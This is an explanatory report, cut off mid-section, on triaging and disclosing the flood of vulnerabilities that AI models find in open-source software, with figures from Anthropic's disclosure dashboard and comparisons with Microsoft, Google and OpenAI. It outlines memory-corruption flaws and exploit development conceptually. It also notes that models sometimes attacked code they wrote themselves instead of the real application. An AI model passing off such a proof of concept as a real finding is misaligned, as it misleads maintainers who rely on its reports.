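# Handling the flood of software vulnerabilities found by frontier AI models

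## How a software flaw is found, reported and fixed

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone can use to break its security, for instance to read private data or take over the machine. People have searched for such flaws for decades, by hand and with automated tools, and have developed customs for reporting them to the code's maintainers, fixing them and warning the public. In 2024 researchers began to find real vulnerabilities with AI models, and by 2026 the models were finding them faster than anyone could check and fix them. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the AI company Anthropic's effort to secure important software, reported that progress was now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching vulnerabilities rather than by finding them.

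### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits

A bug is any mistake in a program. It is a vulnerability only if it lets someone do what the software is supposed to prevent. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988. Its *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviors that allows a violation of a security policy, written or unwritten. The same behavior can therefore be harmless in one program and serious in another. CNCF, the foundation that hosts the Kubernetes server software, gives the example of a program that already requires full administrator rights. If the program lets its user act as an administrator, the user has gained nothing, so the finding falls outside the project's threat model, meaning its account of which attacks it tries to withstand.

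A bug can also become a vulnerability years after it was written. FFmpeg, a library that many video services rely on, handles each frame of a video as numbered slices. Code from 2003 used a special value, stored as 65,535, to mark positions that belonged to no slice. Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, so no slice had that number. After a programmer reorganized the code in 2010, an attacker could build a frame with 65,536 slices, one of which had the same number as the marker, and make the decoder write outside its own memory. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, found the flaw with an Anthropic model after human reviewers and automated tests had missed it for sixteen years.

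They also thought it would be hard to do much with it beyond crashing the program. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to gain something for an attacker, and exploits are far rarer than crashes. When Carlini and colleagues ran the same model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source projects, it produced 595 crashes in the two mildest of five severity tiers and took full control of the program in ten cases. A crash alone can still matter a good deal if the program is a server that other people depend on.

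### One flaw from start to finish

In an invented example, a small open-source library reads image files for other programs. Its maintainer, the person responsible for the code, is an unpaid volunteer. A photo app, a web forum and several Linux distributions include the library in their software, so they and their users are downstream of it.

Before loading a picture, the library multiplies width by height to work out how many bytes of memory to reserve, at one byte per pixel. It keeps the answer in 32 bits, which can hold numbers up to 4,294,967,295. A picture 65,537 pixels wide and 65,536 high has more pixels than that, so the count wraps around past zero and comes out as 65,536. The library reserves that many bytes and starts copying. The first row alone is one byte too long, and every later row writes bytes chosen by whoever made the picture into memory that belongs to other parts of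 the program.

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process among five roles: finder, reporter, vendor, coordinator and deployer. Here an AI company is both finder and reporter, and the volunteer is the vendor, though nobody pays for the product.

A model may find a flaw in one night. In the setup that Carlini and colleagues used, the model works in a container with no internet access. It reads the source code, guesses where something might go wrong, runs the program to test the guess and writes a report. Fuzzing, the older automated method, feeds a program millions of random inputs and waits for a crash. Either method at first produces only a candidate, which is Anthropic's term in *About this dashboard* (2026) for a distinct crash or hypothesis that nobody has yet checked. At this point an attacker learns nothing from the finder, but the source code is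 public, so an attacker with a similar model can run the same search.

The next step is triage, which means checking whether the candidate is real, new and serious, and deciding what to handle first. An analyst opens the oversized picture in the current version of the library, confirms that the library writes outside its memory, and checks recent changes to see whether the maintainer has already fixed the flaw. Since a stranger could upload such a picture to the web forum, the analyst rates the flaw as serious. The picture is now a proof of concept, an input that shows the flaw can be triggered. An intruder who copied the finder's files at this stage could use the picture to crash the forum and would have a good start on a more serious attack.

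The finder then writes to the maintainer privately, with the picture attached. They agree to an embargo, a period in which everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it secret. The maintainer has to repeat the triage, because a stranger's word is not enough to change code that thousands of machines run. A coordinator such as CERT/CC may also warn the Linux distributions so that they can prepare, though CERT/CC cautions that every extra party and every extra week makes a leak more likely. For now the flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability with no available fix.

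The fix might be three lines that reject any picture whose true pixel count exceeds a limit, but even a short fix can fail. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, cites a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability fully. In open source, the fix also reveals the flaw. The maintainer commits it to a public repository, where anyone can see that the library now checks image sizes and work out what happens in copies without the check. *SoK* reports that Anthropic's model, starting from public patches, wrote exploits for web browsers within hours.

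The maintainer then packages the corrected code as a new version, called a release. If that takes another two weeks, attackers have the patch two weeks before ordinary users do. A public advisory comes out with the release or soon after, telling users what the flaw is and which versions contain it. The flaw usually also gets a CVE record, the public entry that gives each known vulnerability a standard identifier. Attackers read advisories too, so a maintainer may be tempted to ship the fix without mentioning the flaw. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF)'s *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, written for volunteers like this one, advises against that even when one of the project's own maintainers found the flaw, because downstream users cannot act on a problem they don't know about.

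The patch protects users only once it is installed. Before that, the distributions have to rebuild their packages and the photo app's developers have to release an update containing the new library. Security researchers call a vulnerability that is publicly known but still unpatched on many machines an N-day. An attacker can read the advisory, study the patch and look for people who have not yet updated. According to a measurement that Lbath and colleagues cite, a patch for software on company staff computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines. In 2000, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the whole period a "window of exposure", in a newsletter that the University of Fribourg quotes in its chronology of the disclosure debate. By that definition, the window stays open until users install the patch.

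### Why the maintainer hears first

The invented case followed coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainer privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline, commonly 90 days. Finders could instead publish everything immediately, which is called full disclosure, or never tell anyone.

The case for full disclosure was once strong. According to Schneier's *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), researchers first sent details of flaws to software companies in private, and the companies ignored them. Researchers then announced that flaws existed without giving the details, and the companies called the flaws theoretical. The companies fixed the code only after researchers published the full details. Schneier argues that a vulnerability hurts users much more than the company that sold the software, so the company will pay for a repair only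 when the flaw becomes a public embarrassment.

The drawback of full disclosure is that attackers learn of the flaw on the same day as everyone else. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response center, called the practice "information anarchy" and asked researchers to keep the details to themselves. Schneier (2001) disputed this position in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*. Coordinated disclosure, which its early supporters called "responsible disclosure", emerged from this dispute as a compromise. The company gets time to fix the flaw before the details are published, and the threat of publication pressures it to do so. Schneier accepted this arrangement only as long as researchers remained willing to publish if the company failed to act.

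OpenSSF's *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures* now recommends coordinated disclosure for most open-source projects. Schneier's economic argument fits those projects less well, because he was writing about companies that could fix their code and preferred not to. A volunteer with a day job may very much want to fix the code but lack the time, and a deadline doesn't give them more of it.

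Indefinite secrecy relies instead on nobody else finding the flaw. Coordinated disclosure relies on the same thing for a shorter time, since an embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. The risk in both cases depends on the rate of rediscovery, meaning how often a second party independently finds the same flaw. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Ablon, Healey and colleagues, 2017) presented an estimate from the research institute RAND of 5.7% a year for zero-days in private hands, which stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) covered more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and reported a rate of 12.7% overall, ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for the Android phone system. The figures are not directly comparable, because the second is a share of a whole dataset rather than a yearly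 rate, and the RAND estimate varies with the interval chosen, but in both, rediscovery is the exception.

The RAND figure, a 5.7% yearly chance that someone else finds a given flaw, can be roughly converted to a chance for any embargo length. If the risk is spread evenly over time, the chance of independent discovery within *t* years is 1 − e^(−λt), with λ about 0.059. Over a 90-day embargo that is about 1.4%, a small risk to accept in return for giving the maintainer time to work. If cheap, capable tools made independent discovery twenty times as frequent, a number picked purely for illustration, the chance over the same 90 days would be about 25%, and a long embargo would look much less safe.

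### From Big Sleep to open-weight models

In early October 2024 Google's Big Sleep, an agent built on the Gemini 1.5 Pro model, found a memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Google Project Zero (2024), the company's vulnerability research team, believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable flaw of this kind in widely used software. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release. The team then failed to find it again with 150 CPU-hours of fuzzing, but still expected a fuzzer made specially for the target to do at least as well as the agent. By October 2025, however, agents could discover, confirm and patch real vulnerabilities without human help, according to Lbath and colleagues. On April 7, 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners. Carlini and colleagues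 had used the model to find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and browser. In May outside testers judged that 96% of the flaws reported by Aikido Attack, a commercial agent open to any customer, were real. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anybody can download and run, came out in August. In Anthropic's own comparison on a benchmark of browser flaws, GLM 5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview.

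Flaws are now found in large numbers, and there are signs that it is no longer rare for several parties to find the same one. Lbath and colleagues describe a flaw in the PHP programming language that three parties reported within six weeks in the autumn of 2026, and that attackers tried to exploit before the embargo ended. Linux maintainers now ask finders to treat any bug found with a language model as already public. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed the findings that Anthropic had revealed and counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. These cases don't establish a new rediscovery rate to compare with 5.7%, but they all suggest that rediscovery is becoming more common.

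By May 22, 2026, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 candidate flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) stated on its disclosure dashboard that by November 2 it had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629 of those findings, about one in eight. Some of the reports were recent, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the true share fixed is probably higher.

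With numbers like these, people have to make choices at every stage. A company with thousands of candidates has to decide which ones a human expert should check first, and how many reports to send to one maintainer and how fast. Maintainers have to decide which reports they will accept, and someone has to find the money or the people for the extra work. If a model wrote the fix, a person must decide how much checking it needs before it is added to the software. Finders and maintainers have to agree on how long to keep the flaw secret, and operators decide how soon to install the fixed release. AI companies choose what to withhold, from the details of a flaw to the model that found it, and how far to let outsiders check their claims. Governments, which may want to keep a flaw and use it, must decide whether to report it. Public records of fixes and attacks give a first, partial measure of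 how well this is going.

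## Sorting the model's findings before anyone is told

A model that searches a large project overnight produces many candidate vulnerabilities. Some are serious flaws, some are duplicates, and some are mistakes. Triage narrows them down to reports that a maintainer can act on. Much of this work happens inside the AI company, or at firms it pays, before the maintainer hears anything.

Anthropic has its Claude models make the first pass over their own findings. In an early round that produced more than 500 confirmed flaws, Claude removed duplicates and reordered the findings before any researcher looked at them, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its own staff or one of six outside security firms then reproduce the flaw, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write the report. CNCF guidance, whose contributors include staff from Microsoft and Google's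 Project Zero, asks anyone who runs a scanner to do similar work, but puts more weight on whether the flaw matters under the project's own rules.

### From candidate to report

The analyst first has to reproduce the flaw. For the image library in the earlier example, that means building the current version with AddressSanitizer, a tool that halts a program when it touches memory it did not reserve, and opening the oversized picture. If the program halts at the bad write, the flaw is real. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's researchers concentrated on memory flaws because they are the easiest to confirm objectively. Other flaws give no such signal. A login check that accepts a forged certificate runs normally, so the analyst has to know what the program should have refused.

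A proof of concept can also run without showing that the application is vulnerable. CNCF says a few of those its projects received were only unit tests, which exercise one piece of code in isolation and don't show that an attacker could reach it through the application. In others, the model had written code resembling the application and attacked that instead. This is easier than attacking the application itself, and CNCF takes it as a hint that the application is safe. The projects also received some proofs of concept that did not compile.

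Next the analyst checks for duplicates in the project's history and among the finder's other reports. The faulty multiplication in the image library might crash the program in any of the routines that copy rows, convert colors or draw thumbnails. A model that starts from each of those files may write three reports that a single three-line fix would resolve. The place where a program crashes is a poor guide to whether two reports describe the same flaw. Anthropic lists a flaw in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, as an overflow in "sanitizer_common_interceptors.inc", line 827. That file is part of AddressSanitizer, which substitutes its own versions of the standard memory functions, so two unrelated flaws can halt a program at the same line. Counting reports can also understate the number of flaws. One finding in the FreeBSD operating system combined two flaws and now has two CVE records.

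The next step is to check the flaw against the project's threat model. As a quick check, CNCF suggests giving a language model the threat model and a description of the flaw, and asking which part of the threat model the flaw compromises, if any. If the image library is documented as safe only for files made by its own converter, the maintainer may regard the oversized picture as out of scope, even though the web forum uses the library to process strangers' uploads. Many projects have no written threat model, so the finder has to guess what is in scope.

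Whether an attacker can reach the flaw depends on the code around it. The analyst traces the path from input an attacker controls, here the width and height in an uploaded file, to the faulty line, and looks for any check along the way that would stop the attack. If the forum rejects pictures more than 10,000 pixels wide before calling the library, its users are safe, but the photo app's users may not be.

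The last step is to give each candidate a severity rating, usually low, medium, high or critical, and a place in the queue. Anthropic prioritizes critical and high findings. No person has looked at a candidate when it joins the queue, so the order has to depend largely on the model's own rating. A serious flaw that the model rates as medium may therefore wait a very long time.

### Anthropic's counts

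Anthropic publishes how many findings reach each stage. These are its figures for November 2, 2026, with the shares worked out from them.

| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 | 94.2% of reviewed |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | 31.0% of valid |
| Reported directly, without that review | 3,225 | 8.5% of candidates |
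| All findings reported | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 3,635 | 71.5% of reported |
| Patched by the maintainer | 629 | 12.4% of reported |

The outside firms have reviewed about one candidate in six, and they are falling behind. They had reviewed 5,008 by August 26, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), and reviewed another 1,368 by November 2. Over roughly the same period the models added 11,813 candidates, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). At this rate of review, the firms would need more than four years to finish the other 31,590, even if the models found no more, though some of those have already gone to maintainers unreviewed. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who follows the program, made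 a similar estimate in June from the rate of reporting. His *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026) gives about 2.4 years for the 23,019 candidates at that time.

Fewer than a third of the valid findings have been reviewed and then reported. Anthropic says this is partly because it and the firms have not yet had the capacity to report many of the flaws they have confirmed. The other 4,147 must also include some that someone had already reported and some that the maintainer would not fix, but the dashboard does not give a figure for each group.

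VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes, while Anthropic counts 629. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German article that compares the two sets of numbers, explains the difference. VulnCheck's figure matches the number of findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists the findings Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic's figure covers every reported flaw for which the maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied to Anthropic. The two counts also show different trends. VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes between September and November, while Anthropic's count rose by 208 from the September figure of 421 reported in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Anthropic's broader count is the better measure of what maintainers have repaired, since maintainers can fix a flaw without replying to the report.

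### What the 94.2% measures

Anthropic defines its true positive rate as the share of firm-reviewed findings that the firm confirmed as real. "Real" includes flaws that somebody had already reported and "won't fix" findings, which the maintainer is unlikely to repair because they fall outside the threat model or sit in code that attackers can rarely reach. The rate relies on the firms' verdicts because they finish their review before the maintainer sees a report. But a report on a known flaw is of no use to the maintainer, so the 94.2% rate overstates the share of useful findings.

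A smaller test gives some idea of the size of the overestimate. Anthropic had penetration testers, who are paid to break into systems with the owners' permission, check 97 high- and critical-severity findings that an early version of an automated scanner had made in 48 projects. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one finding (1%) was invalid and 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings. The remaining 85 (88%) met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure.

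The rate also can't be assumed to hold for the candidates still in the queue, because the firms don't review a random sample. In May, Claude had rated 6,202 of 23,019 candidates, or 27%, as high or critical. Among the findings that people had reviewed by then, the share was about 90%. Multiplying 37,966 by 94.2% to get some 36,000 vulnerabilities would assume that the other candidates are as likely to be real as the ones Anthropic chose to check first.

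The blog Shostack + Friends made the opposite mistake. It divided Anthropic's May projection of nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws by all 23,019 candidates to get a true positive rate of about 17%. But Anthropic had based that projection only on the 6,202 candidates that Claude rated high or critical, multiplying their number by 62.4%, the share that reviewers had confirmed as high or critical. Dividing by 23,019 treats every medium and low candidate as false, along with every real flaw that reviewers downgraded below high. The true positive rate among the unreviewed candidates could be well above 17% or well below 94%, and measuring it would require reviewing a random sample.

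The recent rise is also odd because new reviews alone cannot account for it. The rate was 90.8% in May, based on 1,900 reviews, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). On August 26 it was 91.4%, with 4,576 valid findings out of 5,008. If every one of the next 1,368 reviews had confirmed a real flaw, the rate on November 2 would have been 93.2%. It was 94.2%, because the number of valid findings grew by 1,433, more than the number of new reviews. Anthropic must have changed some earlier verdicts or which findings it counts. There may be a good reason, but the company's notes on the November update explain only why three of its reporting totals went down.

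### Reporting the same flaw twice

Those three totals went down because of duplicates. In September the ledger had two entries marked as duplicates, and by November it had 1,654, more than a fifth of its 7,349 entries. Anthropic marks an entry as a duplicate when the flaw is the same as another of its own findings. It marks an entry that repeats a publicly known issue as "withdrawn", a group that had grown to 419 by November. VulnCheck took the jump in duplicates as confirmation of an earlier warning that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic withheld them, but Anthropic's definitions suggest that the jump came from its own repeated findings.

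So the models had found the same flaws repeatedly, and neither the automatic pass nor anyone at Anthropic had noticed in time. Many of the duplicates had already reached maintainers as separate reports. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on October 8 Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers who had asked for everything. On November 2 its count of direct reports was 3,225. The difference is close to the number of duplicates, which suggests that most of them were sent directly to maintainers without outside review.

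Other people sometimes find and fix a flaw first, as in the 18 already-patched cases mentioned earlier. In another case, which Garrity described in June, the security company AISLE had found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report arrived. A search for existing fixes goes out of date while a finding waits in the queue, so an analyst who searched in July has to search again before sending the report in September.

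### Disagreement about severity

Claude rates flaws as more serious than human reviewers do. By May 22, people had reviewed 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 valid and kept the high or critical rating for 1,094, so nearly a third of the real flaws were milder than Claude had rated them. Maintainers seem to be stricter still. Garrity compared the findings in the September ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers therefore agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high and critical ratings, while the reviewers in May agreed with 69% of its ratings on the findings they judged valid. The two sets of findings differ, so the true gap between reviewers and maintainers may be smaller or larger.

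Part of the disagreement would appear even if Claude's ratings were right on average. Anthropic has people check the top-rated findings first, and these will include some that Claude overrated. The flaws that Claude underrated stay in the queue, where nobody corrects their ratings. A maintainer's rating is also not always better than Claude's. The author of the image library may never have heard of the web forum, and may rate the flaw as if people only opened pictures they had taken themselves.

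The ledger doesn't show how each party arrived at its rating, so an outsider can't tell from it who is right. Security teams commonly rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. The assessor answers fixed questions: whether the attack works over a network, how difficult it is, what access the attacker needs beforehand, whether a user has to do something for it to work, and how badly it harms the system's secrecy, integrity and availability. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10.

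In the oversized picture example, two careful assessors could give the same faulty multiplication very different scores under CVSS version 3.1. One is thinking of the web forum and believes an attacker could take over the server just by uploading the file, which scores 9.8 (critical). The other is thinking of someone opening the file on a laptop and believes the program will only crash, which scores 5.5 (medium).

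If Anthropic published the answers along with the ratings, a reader could check whether Claude tends to assume that attackers have network access they lack, or that a bug allows a takeover when it can only cause a crash. Garrity pointed out in June that Claude, the firms and the maintainers may not have used the same method. In September he suggested that the model was making a generic judgment, and that a prompt written by someone who knows severity rating well might produce much better ratings. That is plausible and would be easy to try, but the published ledger doesn't contain enough information to test it.

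### Filtering harder before reporting

Microsoft has automated more of the procedure with a system codenamed MDASH, which it announced on May 12, 2026. The team that built it includes former members of the group that won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest in automated bug-finding and repair (Microsoft, *Defense at AI speed*, 2026). Separate AI agents scan the code, debate each candidate flaw, validate it, remove duplicates and test whether an attacker could exploit the flaw in practice (InfoQ, 2026).

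The early results were good but hard to interpret. Microsoft planted 21 flaws in private test software, and MDASH found all of them with no false alarms. It also found 96% of the known past flaws in one Windows component and 100% in another. Tests with known flaws show how many a system misses, but they are less informative about how many false positives it produces on ordinary code. iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* notes that Microsoft gave no false positive rates and did not say how many candidates MDASH produced in finding the 16 Windows flaws that Microsoft later patched.

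*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, November 17, 2026) describes a later pilot in which Microsoft and its code-hosting site, GitHub, reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than one raw finding in twenty became a report. Anthropic has reported 13.4% of its candidates, or about one in seven. The comparison is loose because Microsoft and Anthropic may count raw findings differently.

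Despite its stricter filter, the pilot sent more reports to each project. Its six projects received 99 reports, or about 16 each, whereas Anthropic sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects, an average of about seven and a half. Each of the pilot's reports should have been more likely to be worth opening. But a filter that discards at least 95% of its input may also discard some real flaws, and the pilot's totals aren't enough to tell how many.

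OpenAI and Google don't seem to have published comparable counts. Trail of Bits, a security firm, keeps the closest equivalent, a public tally of an AI-assisted effort covering 70 open-source codebases. It lists 2,036 reports, of which 466 have led to a merged fix and another 213 to a fix awaiting a decision. The tally covers only filed reports, so it doesn't show how many candidates the firm discarded first. Anthropic's numbers have drawn the most criticism partly because Anthropic has published the most.

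### Who should do the checking

Anthropic has concluded that people cannot check everything. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 8, 2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 candidates and reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. The service launched that day sends a project the model's reports as soon as a scan finishes, with no human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes this as an optional fast track for established projects that already keep up with verified reports of high and critical flaws. Before the scan, maintainers can specify which inputs the scanner should treat as hostile and how it should rate severity. This should prevent some of the mistakes about threat models, because maintainers know their own project's threat model.

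Some maintainers like the reports they have received. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He found reports with a working exploit especially useful because they let an engineer verify the flaw right away.

The results for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, were much worse. In May 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, went through five findings from Mythos Preview. Three were false, one was a bug with no effect on security, and one was a low-severity vulnerability. In November he said that Anthropic had sent 45 more reports. VulnCheck, which attributes them to the new scanner, gives the status of 34: 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities, and nine had not yet been assessed.

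These results conflict less than they seem to, because the testers asked whether a finding met Anthropic's criteria and Stenberg asked whether it was a vulnerability in curl. But they imply very different amounts of wasted work. The test of 97 findings produced about one wasted report for every seven useful ones, while curl has rejected about three reports for every one it confirmed. CNCF estimates that a maintainer may need hours or days to evaluate a single report. If each took four hours, for example, a maintainer would spend about 35 minutes on wasted reports for every useful one at the first rate, and nearly 13 hours at the second. Most maintainers would probably be glad to accept raw reports at the first rate, but at the second, a volunteer would be doing the AI company's triage for it and finding only minor flaws.

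Human review delays reports, and while a confirmed flaw waits for somebody to write it up, the maintainer can't fix it and an attacker may find it. Careful checking does seem to work on a small scale. KIberblick's publisher runs a scanner, checks every finding before reporting it, and says that maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports. But those reports went to 15 projects, and Anthropic is trying to cover hundreds.

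The right route depends on the project, so a finder should keep human review as the default and send raw reports only to projects that ask for them, as the scanner does. A finder could also track how projects respond to those reports. If a project rejects most of the first 20, a person should review the next 20 before they are sent. Anthropic lets maintainers pause the reports or leave the service, but this relies on maintainers to notice the problem. Anthropic's true positive rate wouldn't show it, because the rate counts only the outside firms' verdicts, not maintainers' rejections. VulnCheck suspects that the program lacks this feedback altogether. Anthropic could address that by publishing the share of findings that maintainers accept as new vulnerabilities alongside the share that its firms confirm.

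## Reporting to maintainers at a pace they can handle

After triage, the finder has to decide how many reports to send the maintainer as well as what to put in them. A vague report about a real flaw can waste as much time as a false one. In March, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) described how volunteers' inboxes were filling with AI-written reports that lacked specific details. By May, even careful reports were causing trouble. Several maintainers had told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

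### What a usable report contains

The maintainer will repeat the triage, and a usable report makes that quick. For the image library in the earlier example, the report would start with the affected versions, if possible as a range of commits (individual changes in the code's history). It would also name the exact build that failed, because a version number can omit important details. Syed and Khan (2026), in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*, point out that a flaw seen when PHP runs inside a web server may behave differently when PHP runs as a separate process.

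The report then describes the path the analyst traced from the uploaded file to the faulty multiplication. A maintainer who knows of a check the finder missed can stop reading there.

Next comes the proof of concept, here the oversized picture, with the commands to build the library and open the file. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) adds a Docker image where feasible, meaning a packaged copy of the test environment, so that the maintainer doesn't have to reconstruct it. Syed and Khan propose a stricter test with three runs:

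D = V ∧ ¬N ∧ ¬F

V is true if the vulnerable build fails on the proof of concept, N if a harmless control input also triggers the failure, and F if a fixed build still fails. The finding passes only if V is true and the other two are false. The oversized picture should crash the current library, an ordinary picture should not, and the oversized picture should no longer crash a copy with the three-line fix. The control run catches a test setup that crashes on everything, and the last run catches a fix that doesn't remove the flaw. Syed and Khan don't require a fixed build before a private report, since the maintainer may need the warning before anyone has written a fix. They have tested their rules only on 675 constructed cases, so nobody yet knows how much time the extra runs would save a real maintainer.

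A severity rating is much more useful when the finder explains it. If the rating is "Critical, assuming a server opens pictures from strangers", the maintainer can correct the assumption without redoing the analysis. A proposed fix also helps, even a rough one. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company includes a candidate patch when its tools have produced one, labels where the patch came from, and offers to work with the maintainer on a version fit for release. Lbath and colleagues advise finders to attach a fix to every report, though they present this as their own untested deduction.

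The report should also state that an AI model found the flaw. Models make characteristic mistakes, such as attacking a copy of the code they wrote themselves instead of the real code, and a maintainer who knows a model found the flaw will check for those first. Linux maintainers also need this information to apply their policy of treating AI-found bugs as already public.

Reports have to reach the right person privately. Many projects list a security address in a SECURITY.md file next to the code, and many websites list one in security.txt. OpenAI prefers a security email address or GitHub's private reporting form, and by default avoids public trackers, where an attacker could read the report as soon as the maintainer does. If a project lists no private contact, the finder can ask for one in public without describing the flaw, or go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The finder also has to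 report to the project that contains the flaw. If a photo app crashes because of a bug in an image library, the report should go to the library's maintainer, who can fix it for every app that uses the library.

### What the companies promise

Anthropic and OpenAI both have written rules for reporting flaws in other people's software, and they are strict about different things.

Anthropic says a human researcher has generally reviewed and confirmed each finding it reports, and that it clearly labels findings that came from AI. Before sending a large number of findings to one project, it tries to agree with the maintainers on a pace they can sustain. This pacing does not apply to flaws that attackers are already using. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (November 16, 2026) keeps the rule on pace but shortens the policy's deadlines starting January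 1, 2027.

The word "generally" allows for many exceptions. By November 2, 63% of the findings Anthropic had reported had gone to maintainers without a check by the outside firms. Anthropic's dashboard lists maintainers' requests as one reason for these direct reports but doesn't show how many were sent for that reason.

Under OpenAI's policy, when an automated system finds a flaw, a security engineer checks the report for accuracy and reproducibility before it leaves the company, and a program manager then handles the correspondence. The current text dates from September 22, 2025, and Syed and Khan were still citing it after PHP's security release in October 2026. That text replaced or revised a policy first announced in June 2025, when OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) gave the growing capability of AI systems as the reason for having one. But the policy has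 no rule on volume. One of its principles is "High scale, low friction", and OpenAI could send a maintainer 200 validated reports in a morning without violating the policy.

OpenAI is also looser about labelling, and does not promise to mark every report as AI-found. It credits discoveries to "OpenAI Security Research - Aardvark", after its AI security agent, and may name the system or agent involved.

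OpenAI and Anthropic ask maintainers for consent at different points. OpenAI usually publishes a flaw only with the maintainer's explicit permission, though it lists exceptions, including active attacks and maintainers who don't respond. Anthropic seeks agreement on the pace of reports and then publishes on a deadline. A volunteer with little time therefore gets more protection from Anthropic's rule before the reports arrive and more from OpenAI's afterwards. Neither rule is a firm commitment, since OpenAI reserves the right to deviate from its policy and Anthropic qualifies most of its promises with "aim to" or "generally".

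Google and Microsoft are easier to compare by the reports they have sent. Google's Big Sleep had made 87 reports by October 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues, which is too few for a rule on pace to matter much. Microsoft's pilot with GitHub sent each project about twice as many reports as Anthropic has on average. If Microsoft extends the pilot to hundreds of projects at the same rate per project, it will need an agreed pace more than Anthropic does.

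### Ways of sending the findings

A finder can send a few carefully chosen reports, as Big Sleep does. Its staff then have time to study each flaw and answer questions about it, but most of what a modern model finds stays in the queue. Bulk reporting covers far more projects but leaves less time for each report. People can still review bulk reports before maintainers receive them, as the firms do for many of Anthropic's. *OpenAI хоче знаходити та виправляти помилки у відкритому коді* (Сизов, 2026) reported in June that security engineers in Patch the Planet, OpenAI's program with Trail of Bits, are supposed to check findings before maintainers see them.

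Some maintainers would rather receive every finding at once and sort them themselves. Anthropic had sent 1,129 unreviewed findings to such maintainers by May 22, and in October it made this a standing service called OSS Scanner. A core maintainer enrolls by submitting a change to the service's GitHub repository. For each application, Anthropic considers how many other projects depend on the software and whether it handles input from strangers. It normally turns down brand new projects and forks, which are modified copies of other projects.

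After the first scan, the maintainer gets a bundle of reports by email. According to Pogorelec, later scans look for flaws in new code and for ones the model missed earlier, and how often they run depends partly on demand and on how widely people use the project. The maintainer can tell Anthropic what kind of patches would be useful. Unreviewed findings have no mandatory disclosure deadline. If Anthropic later validates one through its normal process, a deadline may start when it tells the maintainer it has done so.

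The arrangement is reasonable because the reports have no publication deadline. Maintainers take over the checking, but they can set aside a doubtful report without worrying that Anthropic will publish it. The service is for projects that already keep up with verified reports, so it offers little to the volunteers furthest behind, who need fewer and better reports.

### How many reports end in a fix

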